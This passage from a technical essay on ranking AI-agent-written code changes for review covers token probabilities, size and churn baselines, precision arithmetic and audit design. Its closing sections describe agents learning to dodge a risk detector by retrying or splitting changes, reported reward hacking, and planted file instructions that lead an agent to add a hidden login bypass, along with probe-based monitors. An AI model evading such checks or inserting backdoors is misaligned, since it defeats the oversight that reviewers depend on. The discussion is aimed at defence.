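These results may not apply when the scoring model also wrote the code. The language model in that study scored code written by developers, who can easily type something to which the model assigns a low probability. A generating model usually picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability. If it always picks the most probable token, no alternative can have a higher probability than the chosen one. Lines with a typical token probability of 1.6% should therefore be rare, which leaves less variation to separate faulty lines from sound ones.

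The kinds of fault probably change as well. A model that follows the patterns in a file is likely to write `trySuccess` where the rest of the file does, so it would avoid the mistake that was easiest to detect. It could still copy a familiar line into the wrong place, as the developer did with `maxChunkSize`. The remaining faults would be those this kind of score tends to miss, which may be one reason Andriushchenko and colleagues found token probabilities almost useless for locating faulty lines in generated code.

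A generating model has one advantage over a model trained only on the project's code, which is access to the request. If the request is unclear about whether to use `<` or `<=`, the generating model's probabilities can reflect that uncertainty, while the other model may score both operators as typical. A separate model might still flag code that departs from the project's usual patterns. A team could test this with little compute by training a small model on its own repository and using it to score agents' changes.

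### Comparing agents per line changed

Ignoring size can also distort comparisons between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests from five agents, and counted the new issues each request introduced.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share with new issues | New issues per request |
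|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Copilot | 106 | 21% | 2.2 |
| Devin | 100 | 26% | 1.0 |
| Cursor | 40 | 23% | 8.3 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53% | 4.6 |

Cursor's requests averaged about 17 times as many issues as Codex's, largely because one request accounts for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Without it, Cursor's average would be 2.5 issues per request. When the researchers divided the number of issues by the number of lines added and deleted, most of the differences between agents disappeared, and the rest weren't statistically significant, though Cursor still had a higher median number of issues per thousand lines.

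This comparison is too small to show that the agents are equally good. Fewer than a quarter of Cursor's requests had any issues, so a median above zero must have been calculated using only the requests with issues. That would leave nine requests for Cursor and eight for Claude Code, and a test on so few could easily miss a real difference. Only about 4% of the new issues were bugs, and most of the others were code smells.

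Issues per line is the more useful figure when a reviewer's effort depends on the number of lines, and it gives little reason to read one agent's changes before another's. It can also make an agent look better for writing too much. If a 50-line change has one fault, adding 50 unnecessary lines halves its fault rate but leaves the fault in place and gives the reviewer twice as much to read. A team should therefore also compare faults per completed task.

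### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared signals from the generating model with churn or process metrics on the same agent-written changes at equal review effort. Studies of model signals mostly use short programs with no file history, and studies of change metrics mostly use human commits, which have no token probabilities. The comparison with PMD and FindBugs used equal review effort, but the model that scored the code hadn't written it.

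Much of the data for such a study already exists. Silva and colleagues recorded hidden states for thousands of agent runs on SWE-bench tasks, which come from real repositories with a full history. Since the models are open-weight, anyone could run them over the saved text again to compute token probabilities. The study could then work as follows:

1. Take one finished patch per task and keep only those that pass the project's existing tests, since these are the patches a reviewer would normally see.
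2. Label them with stronger hidden tests, and have people read a random sample to find faults that the tests miss or reject wrongly. Label security faults separately.
3. Compute the size and history metrics as they stood just before each patch. Compute token scores over the submitted lines only, and probe scores after the last edit.
4. Rank the patches in random order, smallest-first, by a strong model of size and history, by each model signal, and by size and history together with each signal. Test every risk score both as it is and divided by the cost of review. Train and test on different projects.
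5. Give every ranking the same budget. Measure cost in lines, in lines plus several possible charges per change, and in minutes from timed reviews of a sample.
6. Report recall at 10% and 20% effort, initial false alarms and the number of changes inspected. The main result should be how many more faults reviewers find when the signal is added to size and history.

The study would need many faulty patches. If an agent produced 300 patches that passed the existing tests and a fifth were faulty, there would be 60 faulty patches. Suppose that with the signal, reviewers caught 12 of these that they would otherwise have missed, but missed 6 that they would otherwise have caught. Recall would rise by ten percentage points, but an exact sign test gives p = 0.24, so the gain could easily be chance. With 300 faulty patches instead of 60 and the same proportions, p would be about 0.002. The true uncertainty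 would be greater because patches from the same project resemble each other.

A token score may reflect little more than length, but a probe that detects hard tasks might add information beyond length, since a hard task can have a small patch.

### When a machine does the reviewing

For an automated reviewer, effort means money and waiting time. Part of that effort doesn't depend on the size of the change, because a reviewing agent also explores the rest of the repository. GitHub Copilot's review costs a median of $1.18 at the Balanced level, so a team could budget by number of reviews instead of number of lines.

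This can reverse the ranking again. Suppose every review takes the same effort and the team can review only two of the ten changes. Largest-first selects A and B, which are both faulty. The model signal selects D and G, and smallest-first selects J and I, with one faulty change in each pair. Largest-first is now the best of the three orders, though it was useless to a human who could review only 200 lines.

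But this assumes that the machine finds every fault in the changes it reads, and reviewing agents do worse on large changes. If it had a 40% chance of finding the fault in A or B and an 80% chance in a smaller change, it would find 0.8 faults on average under all three rankings. A team would need to know both the cost and the detection rate for changes of different sizes.

People still have to check the reported findings, so their effort depends on how many there are and how many are real. If each finding takes five minutes to check, a team spends about seven minutes per real issue at the 75% precision that GitHub reports for Balanced, and more than an hour at the 8% precision of the least selective agents on AACR-Bench.

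The compute used to produce the signal should be counted along with the reviewer's effort, especially if the signal requires extra agent runs. A fair test would add machine reviews that use the same amount of compute to the size-based ranking, then count the faults that each approach finds.

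## Combining the signals and acting on a flag

A team can run much of this missing comparison on its own code while using the flags. It should start collecting data on the first day, because some of the data is hard to recover later.

### Building the score

The first step is to record the signals when the model writes the code. For each agent run, the team saves the full text, the model version, the sampling temperature, the token log probabilities and the identifier of the resulting commit. Saving hidden states for every token takes much more space. In Qwen3-4B, the hidden state for each token at each layer has 2,560 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes at two bytes per number. One layer of a 36,000-token run would fill about 184 megabytes, but the state at the last token after the final edit takes only about 5 kilobytes. With an open-weight model, the team can also recompute missing signals later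 from the saved text.

Developers may edit the code before submitting it, and the lines they write have no token probabilities from the generating model. The team should therefore record what share of the submitted lines the model wrote.

The next step is to choose labels. Stronger tests give labels quickly, while bug fixes can take months to appear. Yu, Cogo and colleagues prepared SZZ labels for a Java library in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, and discarded the last year of data because the share of changes labelled faulty fell almost to zero. A detector trained on that year would learn that recent changes are safe. The team also has to record faults that reviewers fix before the merge. Otherwise, a flag that helped a reviewer fix a fault would count as a false alarm.

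The team then fits the size-and-churn baseline, adds the model signals one at a time, and keeps those that improve predictions on later changes. Meta's experience shows why the baseline should come first. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of predicting whether a change would cause a severe fault that affected users: a regression on size, history and author experience, and language models that read the change. The table shows the share of these faults that each method would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes.

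| Share of changes held back | Regression | Language model trained on past faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

Before it was trained on past faults, the same language model caught fewer faulty changes than the regression did at all three levels. The language model hadn't written the changes, so these results don't measure the value of signals from a generating model. But they suggest that a language model may need training on a company's own labels before its signal beats simple measurements.

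Finally, the team calibrates the combined score on changes it didn't use for training, with faulty changes as common as in normal work. A probe that mostly detects hard tasks can stay in the score if each change in the queue comes from a different task.

### When only the text is available

A team using a closed agent can follow the same steps with different data. It saves the task description, the agent's messages and commands, the test results and the submitted change, and it can ask the agent how confident it is. The baseline stays the same. The team can replace the agent's token probabilities and hidden states with a classifier trained to read changes, or with an open-weight model that scores the agent's text.

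*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a system of this kind at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The system uses only the change itself, because historical data goes stale quickly as the company's services change, and newly added teams have no history. On commits from 2024 that the model hadn't seen, it had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788.

Another team can't assume it will get the same precision without knowing how common risky commits were in the test. If half the commits in that test were risky, the model wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound ones. At that rate, its precision would be about 40% for a team with faults in 5% of its changes.

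### How many flags are right

Suppose 1,000 changes arrive in a month and 50 of them are faulty. A detector catches 60% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It raises 30 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only 24% of its 125 flags are right, and it misses 20 faulty changes. The same detector gives very different results when faults are more or less common:

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Faulty changes missed |
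|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 99.8 | 1% | 0.8 |

The last row is close to Meta's situation. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause an outage there, and that holding back the riskiest 10% catches over 40% of outages. Out of 10,000 changes, Meta would hold back 1,000 and catch a little over eight of the roughly 20 that cause outages, or about one for every 120 held back.

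Flags with a precision of 24% can still save reviewers a lot of time. If a careful review takes 20 minutes and always finds the fault, reviewers who follow the flags spend 83 minutes for each faulty change they find, compared with 400 minutes if they picked changes at random.

"10% false positives" can mean that a detector flags 10% of sound changes, as in the example, or that 10% of its flags are wrong. Yu and colleagues cite a 10% limit of the second kind for tools used in code review. To meet that limit with 30 correct flags, the detector in the example could raise only three false alarms, or about 0.3% of the sound changes. In two projects that Yu and colleagues tested, the defect predictor JITLine wrongly flagged just 3% and 1% of the sound changes, yet 51% and 70% of its flags were wrong.

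The threshold depends on how much time the team has for extra reviews. A team with 20 hours a month can handle 60 flags if each review takes 20 minutes, so it sorts last month's changes by score and sets the threshold at the 60th highest. If review times vary, the team works down the sorted list, adding up the estimated minutes, and sets the threshold where the total reaches 20 hours. The threshold can also vary by date. Meta held back 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to fix problems, and 50% in periods of heavy use such as Black Friday.

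### Ordering the queue by consequence

A queue sorted only by the probability of a fault puts a likely mistake in an internal report ahead of a less likely one in the login code. Multiplying the probability by the cost of a failure corrects this. In the following example, cost is measured in hours of work to repair the damage:

| Change | Chance of a fault | Cost if it reaches users | Expected cost |
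|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of an internal report | 40% | 2 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Search filter | 20% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Refund calculation | 5% | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| Login check | 3% | 1,000 hours | 30 hours |

Sorting by expected hours lost reverses the order. Suppose a review takes half an hour and finds 60% of faults. Reviewing the report layout change would save 0.48 hours on average, slightly less than the half hour it takes, while reviewing the login change would save 18 hours. Reviewing login changes would be worthwhile even if only one in 1,200 were faulty, so the team should review all of them, whatever their scores.

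The estimates of repair time don't have to be precise, because repair time varies between kinds of code by far more than any reasonable error in the estimates. Assigning each directory one of three or four levels would probably be enough. For code that controls brakes or a medical device, repair time is the wrong measure, and it is simpler to require a specialist to review every change.

If a detector is trained on severe incidents, its score already partly reflects how much damage a failure would do. Abreu and colleagues' regression also used whether the code belonged to a critical service. Multiplying such a score by the full damage from a failure would count part of that damage twice.

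### Choosing the action

A useful flag tells the developer what to do next. Meta's review page shows reasons for a high score alongside suggested actions. In one example, it recommends a fuller test plan because the existing one is two characters long, smaller changes because this one has more lines than 80% of others, and approval by two reviewers. Other signals suggest other actions:

| Reason for the flag | Suitable action |
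|---|---|
| Repeated answers behave differently | Take an input on which they differ, decide the right output and add it as a test |
| The change is unusually large | Have the agent split it or remove unneeded code |
| The task is hard, or the files have a history of faults | Add a second reviewer who knows that part of the system |
| The code handles logins, payments or untrusted input | Ask a specialist to review it and test it with hostile inputs |
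| A test fails, or a reviewer confirms a fault | Refuse to merge until the agent or a developer fixes it |

A risk score alone is a weak reason to refuse a merge. In the example with 1,000 changes, blocking every flagged change would hold up 95 sound ones to stop 30 faulty ones. Meta blocked changes above its threshold during code freezes, when a fault would have been especially damaging, but developers could wait until the freeze ended or ask a manager for an exception.

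For large changes, reviewers also need to know where to look. Liu and colleagues highlighted the blocks of code that received the most attention from Meta's risk model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, when it scored a change. In 54% of the changes that had caused outages, the two highest-ranked blocks covered the lines responsible. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines, and their coverage was about twice what would be expected from the same number of lines chosen at random. The test included only harmful changes, so it doesn't show how much time reviewers would lose checking highlights in sound ones.

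### What people do with flags

Highlighting tokens by their probability is easy, but it didn't help programmers in the main experiment on the subject. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to correct three short programs written by Codex, an early code model. Each programmer saw one program without highlights, one with Codex's least likely tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens people were most likely to edit.

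| Measure | No highlights | Least likely tokens | Tokens likely to need edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, limited to 10 minutes | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Many of the least likely tokens were harmless choices, such as the name of a new variable. One programmer saw so many highlights that they "completely ignored" them.

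The edit-based highlights had an unusual advantage because they were based on corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same programs. The software highlighted a token if at least four of the six people who worked on that program had changed it. New code has no such record, so the result shows how useful highlights can be when they mostly point to real errors. A team could try to predict edits from its own records of what developers change in generated code.

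Highlights might also lead people to neglect unhighlighted code, but the published averages aren't evidence of this. In the edit-based version, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of correction. If those are left out, the averages imply that about 87% of the rest stayed unchanged, roughly the same as with highlights.

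One of the three programs gives a better reason for concern. It converted numbers to base 7 and added an unwanted zero. The edit-based version highlighted the zero, and deleting it was enough to pass the tests but left another fault. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the half-repaired program, after 6.8 minutes on average. People using the other versions made the same mistake about as often but took longer, so the highlight may have encouraged people to stop early.

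Showing reviewers the history behind a change seems to help more. Yu and colleagues built Gherald, a tool that shows how experienced the author is and how often the affected files and methods have had bugs. They gave it to 26 of 48 participants, who each reviewed three small Java changes.

| Average result | With Gherald | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true order of risk, from 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
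| Share of known faults found | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Known faults found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the third narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0503). The evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests counted only differences in Gherald's favour. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the share of faults found. Two of the three changes each person reviewed were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would respond after weeks of mostly false alarms.

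Yan, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect identification in practice*, tested flags on real work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Their tool used CBS+ to flag 33 of the 205 changes made in one month, within a budget of 20% of the changed lines. Five developers on the project reviewed them and judged 11 to be defective. The developers didn't review any unflagged changes, so we don't know how many they would have judged defective in a random selection.

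False alarms can also damage trust in a tool. *Your AI is impressive, but my code does not have any bugs* (Stradowski and Madeyski, 2025) describes defect prediction for Nokia's 5G software, where wasted investigations made engineers less willing to act on later predictions. When a model's precision was too low, the team forwarded only a fixed number of its most confident predictions. In a cost study, acting on the top ten predictions in each round gave a return on investment of 3.73.

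The team at Nokia also gave engineers who liked the tool more flags with lower confidence, while sceptics received only a few with very high confidence. Stradowski and Madeyski report that the number of sceptics fell meaningfully, but they give no figures and had no comparison group. A team that copies this approach should check that sceptics' code still gets enough review.

### How a system fails after launch

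A detector can become less accurate without any visible error, most suddenly when the generating model is updated. If the new version assigns higher probabilities to everything it writes, a fixed threshold might raise 40 flags a month instead of 125, even though the code has just as many faults. A sudden drop in flags without a matching drop in test failures is therefore a warning sign.

If the team always flags the top 12.5% of changes, the number of flags stays the same even when a new model version shifts the scores. The team should therefore plot scores separately for each version. Before switching, it can also run the new model on a fixed set of past tasks with reliable tests to check both the ranking and the calibration of the scores.

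A slower problem begins when reviewers stop reading unflagged changes. In the example, they would find the 30 flagged faults and none of the other 20. Measured against only the faults reviewers found, the detector would appear to catch 100% instead of 60%. Retraining it on those results, with the missed faults labeled as safe, would make it give similar faults even lower scores. A team can spot this problem when the detector looks nearly perfect in review but unflagged changes keep causing incidents.

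The team can correct this by picking some unflagged changes at random and having someone read them as carefully as flagged ones. Mixing the two in one queue, without showing which are which, keeps reviewers from reading the unflagged changes less carefully.

Suppose the team audits 50 of the 875 unflagged changes each month, which takes about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. Since 20 of the 875 are faulty, the audit finds about one on average and has a 31% chance of finding none, so a month without a find would prove little. After six months, the team might have found seven faults in 300 audited changes, or 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 5%, which means the detector catches between 42% and 79% of faults. This range is wide, but it excludes the 100% that the review results suggested.

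The audited changes can also go into the training data. Each one represents 17.5 unflagged changes (875/50), so it should get a training weight of 17.5, compared with 1 for a flagged change. The team can audit more of its payment or login code as long as it records each change's chance of being picked and adjusts the weights accordingly.

An agent can also learn to avoid flags without fixing the faults. Suppose an agent rewrites its change whenever the detector flags it, and each version is still faulty, with an independent 60% chance of being flagged. The chance that three versions are all flagged is 0.6³, or 22%. The detector's recall therefore drops from 60% to 22% for an agent that tries up to three times, even without any training.

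Training against the detector could make the problem worse. Agents can learn shortcuts that earn a reward without doing what their developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on three benchmarks. The paper's definition includes copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so these aren't rates of faulty code. If agents are rewarded for low risk scores, they could learn to split one risky change into several small ones, or to write familiar-looking code that is still wrong.

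If the agent has adapted to the detector, the number of flags may fall while random audits find as many faults as before, or many scores may sit just below the threshold. The team can make this less likely by keeping the score out of the agent's training and not letting the agent retry until the flag disappears. The team could also run a second detector that the agent never encounters. A growing gap between the two detectors' scores would suggest that the agent has adapted to the first.

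### Confident and deliberate faults

Measures of uncertainty, even combined, won't flag an insecure pattern that the model writes with confidence, because they will all be low. This may have happened with the unsafe YAML parser in the archive importer. That code needs a test with a malicious archive, or a reviewer who knows about the setting.

Deliberate faults are even harder to detect from the model's uncertainty. If a user asks for a hidden way past a login check, or an agent follows an instruction planted in a file to add one, the model's uncertainty may be low as it writes the code. The change can also be small and pass every functional test. Reviewers should therefore always check security-sensitive code, even when its uncertainty score is low.

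Hidden states might reveal deliberate misbehaviour that token probabilities don't. Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, and the probes caught some cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. A probe like this could flag an agent that knowingly cheats on its tests, but not one that makes an honest mistake.

Anthropic already has production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one way to do this. These monitors are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI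 Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Anthropic's monitors look for unwanted behaviour by the model, and Lindsey gives no figures for how well the monitors detect faulty code. Customers of a closed model can't run such monitors themselves, so they must still rely on security tests, specialist review and random audits for code where a fault would do the most damage.
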